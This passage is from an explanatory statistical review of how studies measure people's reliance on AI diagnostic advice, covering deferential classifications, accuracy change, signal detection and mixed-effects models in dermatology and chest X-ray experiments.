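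For 42% of people to end up wrong on both images, each person must have about a 65% chance of a wrong final answer on each one. The advice accounts for 17 of those 65 points, and the other 48 are answers that were wrong from the start. So 17 of every 65 wrong final answers, or 26%, were right at first. This is also the deferential group's first-round accuracy on the AI-wrong images, compared with 71% for the non-deferential group under the same assumptions. These images make up 2 of the 12, so the 45-point difference on them produces a gap of about 7.5 points overall.

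The observed gap was 6.7 points, so equally skilled people could have produced all of it. The gap is therefore not good evidence that less accurate lay people defer more. It also doesn't prove that the two groups were equally skilled, because other assumptions could fit the same results. For example, if some people are much more inclined to follow advice than others, fewer first answers need to have been wrong.

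Selection probably explains less of the gap among PCPs. If all PCPs had an 11.5% chance of being right on each image and kept their first answers, first-round accuracy among those who saw two images the AI got wrong would be about 10% in the deferential group and 18% in the non-deferential group. This difference of roughly 9 points is about half of the 19.4 points that Xu and colleagues report, although their confidence interval includes it.

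A real difference in skill may explain some of the rest, even if it is unrelated to deference. Among doctors who ignored the AI, one who could diagnose 30% of the images alone would have a 49% chance of being classified as deferential, while one who could diagnose only 5% would have a 90% chance. More skilled PCPs would therefore end up in the non-deferential group more often even if everyone ignored the advice.

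A short reasoning test that the PCPs also took provides evidence without the problem of shared answers. It had questions such as how long 50 printers need to print 50 pages if 10 printers need 10 seconds to print 10 pages. (The tempting answer is 50 seconds, but the right one is 10.) Each extra point on the test was associated with a fall of 6.8 percentage points in a PCP's chance of being deferential, although this estimate comes from a linear model of a yes-or-no outcome. Xu and colleagues suggest that weaker critical thinking might explain why deferential PCPs were less accurate at the start. Another possible explanation is that doctors who hurry through the puzzles may also hurry through the photographs, and they would then make more errors on AI-wrong images with or without the AI.

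Like the junior residents in the ear study, less accurate people have better reason than others to accept the AI's answer when it differs from their own. Even a real link between low accuracy and deference would therefore not show that they were deferring unreasonably.

### Radiologists and other physicians reading chest X-rays

An earlier experiment classified physicians by nearly the same rule. In *Do as AI say*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) recruited 138 radiologists and 127 physicians trained in internal or emergency medicine, who read chest X-rays less often. Each physician diagnosed eight cases using a short description of the patient and diagnostic advice. The advice was inaccurate in two of the eight cases, chosen at random for each physician.

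Human experts wrote all of the advice, but the researchers told some physicians that it came from an AI system and others that it came from an experienced radiologist. Radiologists rated the advice as worse when they believed it came from an AI, but the supposed source did not significantly affect how accurately they or the other physicians diagnosed cases. The experiment therefore measures how physicians respond to advice in general.

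Gaube and colleagues call a physician susceptible if she gave a wrong diagnosis in both of the cases with inaccurate advice. By this rule, 27.5% of the radiologists and 41.7% of the other physicians were susceptible. At the other extreme, 28.3% of the radiologists and 17.3% of the other physicians were right in both cases. The researchers conclude that some physicians are consistently susceptible to inaccurate advice, including many whose overall accuracy is fairly high. (A susceptible physician can still score 75% by getting all six of the other cases right.)

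Two cases are too few to show that anyone is consistent. The published percentages imply that radiologists were wrong in 49.6% of the cases with inaccurate advice and the other physicians in 62.2%. Even if every physician in a group had had the same chance of error in each of these cases, many would have been wrong twice and many right twice.

| Cases with inaccurate advice | Radiologists, observed | Identical radiologists, expected | Other physicians, observed | Identical other physicians, expected |
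|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong in both | 27.5% | 24.6% | 41.7% | 38.7% |
| Right in one | 44.2% | 50.0% | 40.9% | 47.0% |
| Right in both | 28.3% | 25.4% | 17.3% | 14.3% |

In each group, only about four more people were wrong in both cases than the calculation predicts. Chance could easily produce an excess of that size in either group, but both groups had one, which hints at some real differences between physicians. With five inaccurate cases instead of two and the same error rates, only about 3% of radiologists and 9% of other physicians would be classified as susceptible if everyone within each group were equally likely to err.

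Which X-rays came with inaccurate advice may also have affected who was classified as susceptible. Physicians did fairly well on one of the eight X-rays even when the advice was inaccurate, and they struggled with another whatever the advice. Inaccurate advice was especially harmful on two others, where the abnormality was in a place physicians often miss, behind the heart or at the top of the lungs. A physician who happened to get inaccurate advice on those two was more likely to be classified as susceptible than one who got it on easier cases.

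None of the characteristics that Gaube and colleagues measured significantly predicted susceptibility. This would be expected if most of the classifications were due to chance, but they may equally have measured the wrong characteristics or had too few physicians to detect a modest effect.

The experiment can't test whether susceptible physicians were less skilled to begin with, because physicians saw the advice from the start, so none gave an unaided diagnosis. For the same reason, some of the errors that got physicians classified as susceptible were probably ones they would have made without the advice.

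### How to improve the measure

Xu and colleagues acknowledge that 12 images per person may be too few to analyse individual patterns. Some improvements would need a new experiment, but others need only the answers they have already collected.

Researchers can compare the initial skill of deferential and non-deferential participants by measuring first-round accuracy only on cases where the AI is right. Those answers aren't used to classify participants, so the overlap disappears. In the example where everyone has a 70% chance of being right, both groups would score 70%. A remaining gap would show that the groups differ in skill, but not that deference is the reason, since skilled people are less likely to be classified as deferential even when they ignore the AI.

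Researchers can also apply the rule to the first answers in the human-first arm to find the share of participants who were wrong on every AI-wrong case before they saw any advice. Subtracting this share from the final deferential proportion gives the change that followed the advice. Under the equal-skill assumptions used above to reproduce the lay results, about 23% of lay people would have met the rule before seeing the advice and 42% afterwards, so the advice would account for about 19 percentage points.

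For free-text diagnosis, the rule should require a match with the AI's wrong answer. A doctor who types "ringworm" when the AI suggests pityriasis rosea would no longer count as deferential. The researchers would have to decide whether the match must be the doctor's first entry or can appear anywhere in her top three. The choice matters because the AI's help raised the PCPs' top-3 accuracy by 43.5 points but their top-1 accuracy by only 21.5. The PCPs often seem to have added the AI's diagnosis to their list without putting it first.

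A stricter version would count only cases in which the AI was wrong and the person's first answer differed from the AI's, so that every final answer matching the AI's would be a change of answer. With only two possible answers, a case would count only if the person was right at first, which would leave some lay people with one usable case and others with none.

The most useful change would be to include more AI-wrong cases. With two cases, a person's measured rate of following wrong advice can only be 0%, 50% or 100%. The original all-or-nothing rule, which requires following the wrong advice in every case, would label as deferential 81% of people who follow wrong advice 90% of the time and 25% of people who follow it half of the time. With ten cases, researchers could estimate each person's rate and would no longer need that rule, which becomes too strict as cases are added: it would label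 only 35% of the 90% group. A threshold of at least eight cases out of ten would label 93% of that group and 5% of those who follow wrong advice half of the time.

Showing each person ten cases where the AI is wrong, while keeping its accuracy at 83.3%, would require 60 images, five times as many as each lay person judged. Researchers could instead use fewer images and make the AI wrong more often, as Schemmer and colleagues did with their hotel reviews, but participants who notice that an AI is often wrong may stop following it.

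## Accuracy change when the AI is right and when it is wrong

The deferential proportion sorts people into two groups. Accuracy change measures how far the advice moved their scores, and in which direction:

accuracy change = share of answers right after seeing the advice − share right before seeing it

Researchers can calculate accuracy change for one participant or average it over everyone in a condition, such as all the lay people who saw heat maps. Suppose a lay person gets 8 of her 12 images right alone and 9 right after seeing the AI's advice. Her accuracy change is 1 ÷ 12, or about +8 percentage points. She may have corrected one answer and left the others alone, or she may have gone from 6 to 9 right on the ten images where the AI was right and from 2 to 0 on the two where it was wrong. In the second case, her accuracy rose by 30 points when the AI was right and fell by 100 points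 when it was wrong, but the overall figure doesn't show either change.

An average can also hide differences between people. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, 76 dermatologists diagnosed images with an AI's predictions alone and then with explanations as well. The explanations raised their average balanced accuracy from 79.9% to 82.7%, but accuracy fell for 20 of the 76 and did not change for 22.

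### Lay people's gains and losses

With the AI's help, lay people's accuracy in the dermatology experiment rose from 69.7% to 75.8%. Xu and colleagues also report the change for each form of advice, in percentage points:

| Form of advice | All 12 images | Ten AI-right images | Two AI-wrong images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic (prediction and confidence only) | +4.8 | +8.6 | −14.6 |
| Heat map | +5.5 | +9.5 | −15.3 |
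| Similar images | +6.3 | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| Language-model text | +7.7 | +13.4 | −21.1 |

These figures come from the preprint. When the study was published, Xu gave Columbia DBMI nearly the same figures for the text form, a gain of about 13% and a decline of about 21%.

The forms of advice rank in the same order in every column. Those that raised people's accuracy more when the AI was right also lowered it more when the AI was wrong.

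The AI-wrong column is based on few answers. With about 78 lay people in each human-first condition, the 21.1-point fall is a net loss of about 33 right answers out of 156, and the 14.6-point fall is a net loss of about 23. That difference of ten answers could easily be chance (p = 0.11), and so could the difference between text and the basic form on AI-right images (p = 0.18). A regression testing whether text widened the gap between AI-right and AI-wrong images gives somewhat stronger evidence (p = 0.03).

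### How accurate the AI has to be

The overall change depends on how often the AI is right. If q is the AI's accuracy, "gain" is the rise on AI-right cases and "loss" is the size of the fall on AI-wrong cases, then:

net change = q × gain − (1 − q) × loss

In Study 1, q was 10/12 for every lay person. For the text form, the formula gives 10/12 × 13.4 − 2/12 × 21.1, or about 7.7 points, which matches the reported figure. For the basic form, it gives 4.7 points, which differs from the reported 4.8 only because of rounding.

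Marzyeh Ghassemi, the experiment's senior author, told Zewe that the model hurts performance more when it is wrong than it helps when it is right. For all four forms, the loss in percentage points was 1.6 to 1.7 times the gain. Lay people's accuracy still rose overall because the AI was right five times as often as it was wrong.

The net change is zero when q = loss ÷ (gain + loss). This break-even accuracy is about 61% for text, 61% for similar images, 62% for heat maps and 63% for the basic form. The values are close because text increased both the gain and the loss by roughly half. A form of advice can therefore influence people much more without needing a more accurate AI to break even.

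| AI's accuracy | Net change, basic form | Net change, text form |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | −3.0 | −3.9 |
| 60% | −0.7 | −0.4 |
| 70% | +1.6 | +3.1 |
| 83.3% (as in Study 1) | +4.7 | +7.7 |
| 95% | +7.4 | +11.7 |

Every row except Study 1's assumes that people would respond to each piece of advice in the same way however accurate the AI was, which is probably untrue. If people ignored an AI that was often wrong, both the gain from right advice and the loss from wrong advice would shrink. A weaker classifier would also make mistakes on easier images, where more people start with the right answer and could be led away from it, but where they may also be harder to mislead.

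Some evidence suggests that results at one level of AI accuracy don't carry over to another. Xu and colleagues compare their experiment with earlier work by Groh and colleagues, who gave PCPs one of two AI systems. The gap in the PCPs' diagnostic accuracy between light and dark skin narrowed with the system that was 84% accurate and widened with the one that was 47% accurate.

### What accuracy change leaves out

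Participants can gain accuracy only on images they first got wrong and lose it only on images they first got right. Lay people started at 69.7%, so if the AI-right and AI-wrong images were equally difficult, their accuracy could rise by at most 30.3 points when the AI was right and fall by at most 69.7 points when it was wrong. With text, they had 44% of the possible gain and 30% of the possible loss. The larger fall in points therefore doesn't mean that wrong advice was more persuasive than right advice, because participants had more right answers to lose than wrong answers to correct.

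The AI-wrong images were probably harder, though. In the Barrett's oesophagus study by Roser and colleagues, the endoscopists' first answers were right in 73% of the decisions where the AI was right but only 45% of those where it was wrong. If lay people were initially right on half of the AI-wrong images, text produced 51% of the possible gain and 42% of the possible loss, which is a much smaller difference. (Relative AI reliance avoids the ceiling on gains because, as *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) explains, it counts only cases in which the first answer was wrong.)

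The limit on losses matters most for the PCPs. Their first diagnosis was right only 11.5% of the time, so their top-1 accuracy could hardly have fallen by more than about 11 points, even if they had followed all the wrong advice.

Accuracy change also subtracts the right answers people abandon from the wrong answers they correct. In the Barrett's study, endoscopists who received right advice corrected 86 errors but abandoned 11 right answers that the AI shared. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (2026) calls abandoning such answers detrimental under-reliance. The net gain was 75 right answers, or 8.5 points.

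The measure counts only right answers, so it misses a PCP's switch from one wrong diagnosis to another. Lay people couldn't make this kind of switch because they had only two possible answers.

People who are already wrong could become more confident in their mistake. Someone who mistakes a melanoma for a harmless mole and then sees the AI agree has an accuracy change of zero, but she may now be less likely to visit a doctor. Zewe reports that lay people were more confident in their wrong answers when they had text from a language model.

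Accuracy counts a missed melanoma and a false alarm equally. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) instead models assisted diagnosis with a loss function, which assigns a weight to each kind of error. The weights matter here because the AI's help raised lay people's accuracy by 11.1 points on moles (about 11 fewer false alarms per 100 images) but by only 0.5 points on melanomas (95% confidence interval −1.2 to 2.3). If missing one melanoma is as bad as ten false alarms, the low end of that interval (1.2 more missed melanomas per 100) would cancel the entire benefit on an equal number of moles.

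### Always following the AI

A lay person who gave the AI's answer for every image would have scored 10 out of 12, or 83.3%. Lay people who saw the AI's advice scored 75.8%, which was less than halfway from their unaided accuracy to 83.3%. Text produced the largest improvement, but it would have raised someone with average unaided accuracy only to about 77%.

Always following the AI means getting every AI-wrong image wrong, which produces the largest possible fall in accuracy on those images and the highest possible deferential proportion. Yet lay people would have got more images right overall by always following the AI than they did by using their own judgement. If the only aim is to get as many images right as possible, a large fall on AI-wrong images doesn't by itself show that people used the advice badly.

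Even so, always following the AI would be sensible for people with a suspicious mole only if they knew it was more accurate than they were on images like theirs. It could do much worse on a blurred phone photograph than on the images the researchers selected.

Researchers usually hope for complementary performance, which *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) defines as an assisted human doing better than either the human or the AI alone. With the AI's help, the lay people did better than they had alone but worse than the AI, which is a common result. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), citing work by Vaccaro and colleagues, notes that complementary performance is more likely when the humans are better than the AI to begin with, but the lay people alone were about 14 points worse.

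### Willingness to follow and ability to discriminate

People can fall short of the benchmark because they are reluctant to take advice or because they take it on the wrong cases. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) separates these with signal detection theory, a method for studying how people tell two kinds of signal apart. Here the two kinds are right and wrong advice. Let h be the person's unaided accuracy, r the rate at which she accepts right advice that could correct her, and w the rate at which she accepts wrong advice that could mislead her. For a question with two possible answers:

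final accuracy = h × q + h × (1 − q) × (1 − w) + (1 − h) × q × r

The first term covers cases in which the person and the AI are both right. The second covers wrong advice that the person rejects, and the third covers right advice that the person accepts. For lay people with text, the terms are 58.1%, 8.1% and 11.2%, which total about 77%.

Signal detection theory then turns r and w into two scores:

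- Discrimination, d′ = z(r) − z(w), is the ability to tell right advice from wrong. It is zero for someone who accepts both equally often.
- Response bias, c = −[z(r) + z(w)] ÷ 2, is the general tendency to reject advice. A positive value indicates reluctance and a negative value indicates readiness to accept.

The function z converts a percentage into a distance from the middle of a normal curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. The table gives estimates of both scores for lay people, based on their accuracy changes. These estimates assume that the images the AI got right were as difficult as the ones it got wrong, and that nobody changed an answer the AI agreed with.

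| Form of advice | Right advice accepted (r) | Wrong advice accepted (w) | Discrimination (d′) | Bias (c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 28% | 21% | 0.24 | 0.69 |
| Heat map | 31% | 22% | 0.29 | 0.63 |
| Similar images | 36% | 24% | 0.33 | 0.53 |
| Language-model text | 44% | 30% | 0.37 | 0.33 |

Lay people were poor at telling right advice from wrong with every form, whereas the clinicians in the ear study by Yi and colleagues had a d′ of about 1.5. The clearest effect of text was to roughly halve c, which measures reluctance to take advice. Text may also have made people slightly better at telling right advice from wrong, but the estimates are too uncertain to be sure. If people were initially right on only half of the images the AI got wrong, lay people's d′ falls to 0.10 for the basic form and 0.22 for text.

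*Beyond AI advice* finds that a neutral bias is best when the person and the AI are about equally accurate. When the AI is clearly more accurate, as it was for the lay people, the person should lean towards accepting its advice. The lay people leaned towards rejecting it with all four forms.

The break-even accuracies also suggest that lay people had some ability to discriminate. Someone who accepts advice at random benefits only if the AI is more accurate than she is, so her break-even point is her own accuracy, which for the average lay person was 69.7%. The actual break-even points were 61% to 63%. (If the AI-wrong images were harder, as in the 50% example, random acceptance would break even at about 65%, which is still above them.)

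*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports a similar pattern in an experiment with an AI that was right on 75% of trials. With one interface, participants followed 67.8% of right advice and 56.2% of wrong advice. With another, they followed 77.4% of right advice and 64.6% of wrong advice. The second interface made them more willing to follow both right and wrong advice, and they made more correct decisions only because most of the advice was right. Across all interfaces, participants overrode the AI in 30.5% of trials, and about two-thirds of those overrides rejected right advice. If they had chosen at random which advice to override, three-quarters of the overrides would have rejected right advice.

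### The decision-theoretic account of reliance

Researchers often define appropriate reliance as following the AI when it is right and not following it when it is wrong. In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo and colleagues argue that this definition leads to contradictions. A person who scores below the AI seems to rely on it too little. But most of her errors may have come from accepting wrong advice, which counts as relying on it too much.

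People don't know whether the advice is right when they decide whether to follow it. A patient who follows an AI that is right 95% of the time has made a reasonable choice even if the AI turns out to be wrong in this case. Guo and colleagues cite Fok and Weld's distinction between judging reliance by its outcome and judging it by whether the strategy was sensible given what the person could know, and they base their own definition of reliance on the strategy.

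What they call a person's reliance level is her switch rate, expressed as a probability. They then imagine a rational decision-maker who sees the case, the person's own answer and the AI's answer, and picks whichever of the two answers is more likely to be right. Comparing real people with her requires four scores:

- The baseline is the score from always following the AI or always following the human, whichever is higher.
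- The benchmark is the rational decision-maker's score.
- The constrained benchmark is her score if she has to accept the AI's answer exactly as often as the real people did, but can choose the best cases on which to do so.
- The last is the score that the real people achieved.

The benchmark minus the constrained benchmark is the reliance loss, which comes from accepting advice too often or too rarely. The constrained benchmark minus the actual score is the discrimination loss, which comes from accepting advice on the wrong cases. Guo and colleagues divide both losses by the difference between the benchmark and the baseline to compare experiments. They measure the losses in points scored because a wrong reliance level doesn't always lower the score. For example, if the person and the AI are both guessing, it makes no difference whose answer the person picks.

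The lay results allow a rough version of this calculation. In their upper estimate of the benchmark, Guo and colleagues effectively assume that the rational decision-maker always knows which answer is right and so fails only when both are wrong. Under the assumptions behind the earlier table, both are wrong on about 5% of images.

| Score | Lay people in Study 1 |
|---|---|
| Own answers only | 69.7% |
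| Actual final answers | 75.8% |
| Constrained benchmark | about 81% |
| Baseline (always following the AI) | 83.3% |
| Benchmark | about 95%, or 92% if they were first right on half of the AI-wrong images |

Lay people switched to the AI's answer on about 12% of all images. If every switch had corrected an error, their accuracy would have been about 81%, so their discrimination loss was 5 or 6 points. The reliance loss was larger, at 10 to 14 points. Both figures are probably too high, because no one could choose perfectly between the two answers. Still, they suggest that lay people lost more accuracy by taking the AI's advice too rarely than by taking it on the wrong images. Xu and colleagues emphasise over-reliance, and wrong advice clearly misled people, but with an AI this accurate, greater reliance would have increased lay people's scores.

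Guo and colleagues reanalysed three earlier experiments. In the first, by Lai and Tan, participants judged whether hotel reviews were genuine. The AI was so much better at this that always following it would have beaten the participants' performance with any form of help. Even the rational decision-maker gained little from seeing the participants' own answers. Guo and colleagues conclude that the experiment was poorly suited to studying complementary performance. The melanoma task has the same problem to a lesser degree.

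Bansal and colleagues avoided this by using an AI about as accurate as their participants on multiple-choice questions from the American law school admission test. Participants working with the AI did better than either did alone, but adding explanations brought no clear improvement, and they suspected that explanations had made people rely on the AI too much. The reanalysis found that participants accepted the AI's answer too often, but that this reduced their performance very little. Most of the loss came from misjudging which questions to accept its answer on. Reducing people's general trust in the AI would do little to fix that, but information about which questions it tends to get wrong might help.

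In the third experiment, by Fogliato, Chouldechova and Lipton, people predicted whether defendants would be arrested again. Some answered before seeing the AI's prediction, and others saw it from the start. The original analysis found no clear difference in accuracy between the two groups. Guo and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that people who answered first had a smaller reliance loss but a slightly larger discrimination loss. Answering first seems to have brought people closer to the right amount of reliance without making them better at spotting the AI's mistakes.

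The framework suits the lay task better than the PCPs' task because it assumes that people end up with either their own first answer or the AI's, whereas a PCP can type a third diagnosis after seeing the advice. It also doesn't separate discrimination loss caused by misjudging how likely the AI is to be right about a particular image from loss caused by misjudging one's own chance of being right.

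## Mixed-effects regression of deference and accuracy change

The 623 lay people in the dermatology experiment gave 14,952 answers, but these answers are not independent, because each person answered 24 times (12 images in two rounds) and everyone's images came from the same pool of 82. Mixed-effects regression estimates the effect of advice while allowing for the repeated people and images. Its fixed effects are averages, such as how much a written explanation adds to accuracy. Its random effects are the deviations of particular participants or images from those averages.

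### Answers that share a person or an image

A participant who distrusts AI will probably reject its advice on image after image. Her 12 responses therefore tell researchers less about people in general than one response from each of 12 people would. How much less depends on the correlation between two responses from the same person, called the intraclass correlation (ρ). If each person gives m responses, then for a simple average:

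effective number of responses = actual number ÷ [1 + (m − 1) × ρ]

With 12 responses per person and a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 2.1, so the 12 responses carry about as much information as 5.7 independent ones. Researchers who ignore this will calculate a standard error (the typical size of an estimate's chance error) that is too small and find "significant" effects too often.

The simplest way to handle repeated answers from the same person is to average them before testing. The eye-tracking study *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* did this, then used a paired t-test to compare each dermatologist's accuracy under two kinds of AI support (p = 0.013). The test uses one difference per dermatologist, so repeated answers don't inflate the sample size. But it doesn't show whether the result would hold for a different set of images.

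Images matter because people tend to misjudge the same moles. The classifier's accuracy in testing suggests that it got about 15% of the 82 images wrong, or about 12 images. About 52 lay people in the human-first arm judged each image that the classifier got wrong. If those 624 judgements were independent, the standard error of the average fall in accuracy would be about 1.5 percentage points. But if the true effect of wrong advice varies between images with a standard deviation of 15 points, having only 12 images adds a standard error of 15 ÷ √12, or 4.3 points, which recruiting more people would not reduce.

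This is a particular problem for comparing AI-right with AI-wrong cases in the dermatology experiment, because the classifier made one prediction per image and so the two groups contain different images. Gaube and colleagues avoided this in their 2021 chest X-ray experiment, where every X-ray could come with either accurate or inaccurate advice.

Comparisons between forms of advice are more reliable because the same images appeared with every form. But Xu and colleagues generated each written explanation only once, without selecting or refining it. A few unusually persuasive explanations for images the AI misdiagnosed could account for much of the apparent effect of text, and a second batch for the same images might mislead people less.

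### The model

Suppose researchers want to compare language-model text with the basic form of advice. For participant i and image j, a suitable model is:

change(i, j) = β₀ + β₁ × wrong(j) + β₂ × text(i) + β₃ × wrong(j) × text(i) + u(i) + v(j) + e(i, j)

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| change(i, j) | +1 if the participant corrected a wrong answer, −1 if she abandoned a right one, 0 otherwise |
| wrong(j) | 1 if the AI is wrong on the image, 0 if it is right |
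| text(i) | 1 if the participant saw text, 0 if she saw the basic form |
| β₀ | Average change with the basic form when the AI is right |
| β₁ | Difference between AI-wrong and AI-right images with the basic form |
| β₂ | Difference between text and the basic form when the AI is right |
| β₃ | The interaction: how much text alters the difference between AI-wrong and AI-right images |
| u(i) | Random intercept for the participant: how far her changes tend to lie above or below the average |
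| v(j) | Random intercept for the image: the same for everyone who judged it |
| e(i, j) | Whatever is left over |

Researchers usually assume that the random intercepts are normally distributed with mean zero, and they estimate the spread of each set. To also include heat maps and similar images, they add a β₂ and a β₃ for each type of image.

Leaving out v(j) adds the differences between images to e(i, j), where the calculation treats them as independent random errors for each participant. The standard errors then reflect how much the result might vary with new people looking at the same images, but not how much it might vary with new images. The variation with new images is more useful to know for anyone planning to release a diagnostic app.

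A model with both intercepts still gives text the same average effect on every image. To allow for the unusually persuasive explanations, researchers would need to add a random slope, which lets the effect of text differ from image to image.

### Working through the lay results

The preprint reports a model of lay accuracy change with these fixed effects. Four of its coefficients are enough to predict the results for text and the basic form:

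| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Basic form | 0.082 | 0.082 − 0.233 = −0.151 |
| Language-model text | 0.082 + 0.051 = 0.133 | 0.082 + 0.051 − 0.233 − 0.113 = −0.213 |

Multiplied by 100, these are changes in percentage points, and all four are within half a point of the observed averages. When the AI is wrong, the effect of text is 0.051 − 0.113 = −0.062, which means text lowered accuracy on those images by 6.2 points more than the basic form did. The interaction coefficient of −0.113 is easy to mistake for this effect, but its size, 11.3 points, is the sum of this extra loss and the extra gain of 5.1 points on AI-right images.

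Xu and colleagues call their regressions linear mixed models, but the preprint does not state which random effects they contain. Most entries in the column headed σ² are squared standard errors, not random-effect variances, so they don't show how much people or images differ. For example, the interaction's 95% confidence interval, −0.216 to −0.010, implies a standard error of 0.053, and the square of that is the 0.0028 in the column.

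The confidence intervals are a better clue to the model's structure. For text compared with the basic form, the interval is 15 points wide for both AI-right and AI-wrong images, although each participant judged ten AI-right images and only two AI-wrong ones. A model of individual answers should have produced a clearly narrower interval for the AI-right images. The equal widths would make sense if the researchers averaged each person's answers separately for AI-right and AI-wrong images, and treated both averages as equally noisy. If so, the model has no image intercept, because the averaging has already removed the individual images.

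On that reading, the reported uncertainty is too large for images the AI got right and too small for those it got wrong. These two errors roughly cancel in the interaction, but the missing variation between images does not, so the interaction's standard error may still be too small.

### Reference categories, covariates and marginal means

A regression needs a reference category for every characteristic that comes in groups, and each coefficient is a difference from that reference. In the lay model, the references are the basic form, a right AI, age 18 to 24, female, American Indian, and no experience of skin disease. The intercept of 0.082 is therefore the prediction for a participant with all those characteristics and a trust score of zero. (Four ratings from 1 to 7 cannot add up to zero, so such a person may not exist, unless the researchers rescaled the score.)

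The interval for the intercept, −0.011 to 0.176 (p = 0.085), therefore shows only that the prediction for one unusual kind of participant is imprecise, not that right advice in the basic form failed to help people reliably. For a white man aged 25 to 34 who is otherwise the same, the model adds 0.009, 0.019 and 0.003, and the predicted gain becomes 11.3 points.

Estimated marginal means remove this dependence on one reference person. Researchers predict the outcome for every combination of characteristics, average the predictions, and compare the averages. The weight given to each group affects the averages but not the differences between forms of advice, because text has the same effect at every age and in every group in this model. The marginal difference between text and the basic form on AI-right images is therefore 0.051, the same as the coefficient.

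Age, gender and the other characteristics are covariates, which account for differences between participants. Random assignment already makes the groups similar on average, so here they mainly reduce noise. The trust score is a questionable covariate because participants rated their trust last, after the form of advice could have influenced it. If text makes people trust the AI more and they follow it more as a result, adjusting for trust removes part of the effect the model is supposed to measure.

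### A significant interaction without a significant difference

The interaction for text is statistically significant (p = 0.032). Yet text did not differ significantly from the basic form on AI-right images (p = 0.183) or on AI-wrong ones (p = 0.108). These results are compatible because the two differences point in opposite directions:

| Comparison of text with the basic form | Estimate | Standard error | Estimate ÷ standard error |
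|---|---|---|---|
| AI-right images | +5.1 points | 3.8 | 1.3 |
| AI-wrong images | −6.2 points | 3.8 | −1.6 |
| AI-wrong minus AI-right | −11.3 points | 5.3 | −2.1 |

An estimate usually counts as significant when it is at least about two standard errors from zero. Subtracting one difference from the other roughly doubles the estimate but increases the standard error by only about 40%, because independent chance errors partly cancel.

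The interaction is also a more direct test of deference than either comparison alone, because it adds the extra gains and extra losses that greater deference produces. It supports the claim that text moved people towards the AI's answer, but it does not establish that text made them do worse on images the AI got wrong. The evidence for that narrower claim is still the comparison with p = 0.108.

Across all 12 images, text added only 2.9 points more than the basic form (p = 0.102), because its extra losses offset part of its extra gains.

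An interaction can also arise from an unexpected place. For the PCPs, the interaction between text and a wrong AI was +12.8 points (p = 0.117), the opposite sign from the lay result. It would be tempting to conclude that text protected doctors from wrong advice. But most of the 12.8 points came from the AI-right images, where text helped the PCPs 10.0 points less than the basic form. On AI-wrong images, the difference in favour of text was only 2.8 points. (The preprint prints an interval of 0.011 to 0.245 for this interaction, which excludes zero and so contradicts the p-value. The standard error implies an interval of about −0.03 to 0.29.)

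### A second estimate that does not match

Xu and colleagues fitted another model to the lay results, with the same covariates. They describe its outcome as the difference between each person's accuracy change on images the AI got right and on images it got wrong. The coefficient for text should then be close to the interaction with its sign reversed, or about 11 points, but it is 4.8 points (interval 0.3 to 9.3, p = 0.035).

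The preprint's description of its methods does not explain the discrepancy, but the second model's coefficients seem to closely resemble the gains on only the images the AI got right. The model's intercept is 8.7 points, and the observed gain on those images with the basic form was 8.6. Text's observed advantage on them was exactly 4.8 points. The resemblance could be a coincidence, and only the analysis code could show whether it is.

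The preprint's main text cites the 4.8 points as evidence that text causes a larger fall in performance when the AI is wrong. If the number describes images the AI got right, it is evidence of a larger gain instead. The interaction of 11.3 points is the safer estimate of how far text widened the gap, because readers can reproduce it from the four observed averages.

### Linear and logistic models

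The models above are linear, which means that each effect adds a fixed number of percentage points. This makes them easy to read, but adding points can produce impossible predictions when the outcome is yes or no. Logistic regression avoids this by working with odds, the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it does not. If p is the probability of a right diagnosis, a logistic version of the model is:

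log[p ÷ (1 − p)] = β₀ + β₁ × wrong(j) + β₂ × text(i) + β₃ × wrong(j) × text(i) + u(i) + v(j)

In a logistic model, each coefficient adds to the logarithm of the odds, which multiplies the odds by a fixed number called the odds ratio. An odds ratio of 2.3 raises a probability of 50% to 70%, but it raises 95% only to 98%.

Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2023), in *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, used a logistic model with random intercepts for both physicians and cases. Physicians diagnosed chest X-rays with correct advice, which came with or without arrows on the image and carried the label of either an AI or a human radiologist. The researchers included the physician intercept because physicians differ in skill and the case intercept because X-rays differ in difficulty. They reported how much variation each accounted for:

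| Source of variation | Variance (log-odds scale) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 0.60 | 12% |
| Cases | 1.10 | 22% |
| Remaining variation (fixed at 3.29 in any logistic model) | 3.29 | 66% |

Diagnostic accuracy varied more between X-rays than between physicians. In the model, a physician in the reference group has an 85% chance of diagnosing an average case correctly. That chance falls to 67% on a case one standard deviation harder and rises to 94% on a case one standard deviation easier. With only six cases, the estimate of 1.10 for the variation between cases is very uncertain, but a model without case effects would have treated all of this variation as noise.

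As in the linear model, the coefficients depend on the reference categories. The odds ratio of 2.30 for arrows applies only to advice with the human label, which is the reference category. For advice with the AI label, the odds ratio is 2.30 multiplied by the interaction of 0.57, or 1.31. The interaction is not significant (p = 0.139), so the data are also compatible with arrows helping equally under both labels.

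The choice of scale can change a conclusion. In the 2021 experiment, Gaube and colleagues compared accurate and inaccurate advice with separate logistic models for radiologists and for other physicians:

| | Right with inaccurate advice | Right with accurate advice | Difference | Odds ratio from these percentages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologists | 50.4% | 90.5% | 40.1 points | about 9 |
| Other physicians | 37.8% | 75.3% | 37.5 points | about 5 |

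The accuracy of the advice affected both groups about equally when measured in percentage points, but affected the radiologists almost twice as much when measured in odds. Both descriptions are correct, so anyone claiming that one group is "more affected" by advice needs to name the scale. The interaction between text and AI accuracy among lay people depends less on the scale, because text's estimated effect was positive when the AI was right and negative when it was wrong, and these signs are the same in percentage points and odds.

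The 2021 models also include a random slope, which lets the effect of inaccurate advice vary from physician to physician. It adds a term s(i) × wrong to the equation, where s(i) is how much more or less than average physician i's accuracy changes when the advice is wrong. The spread of s(i) directly measures how much physicians differ in susceptibility, and its estimate uses every answer. The researchers describe no random effect for the X-rays, although performance varied considerably across the eight X-rays.

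### One deferential label per person

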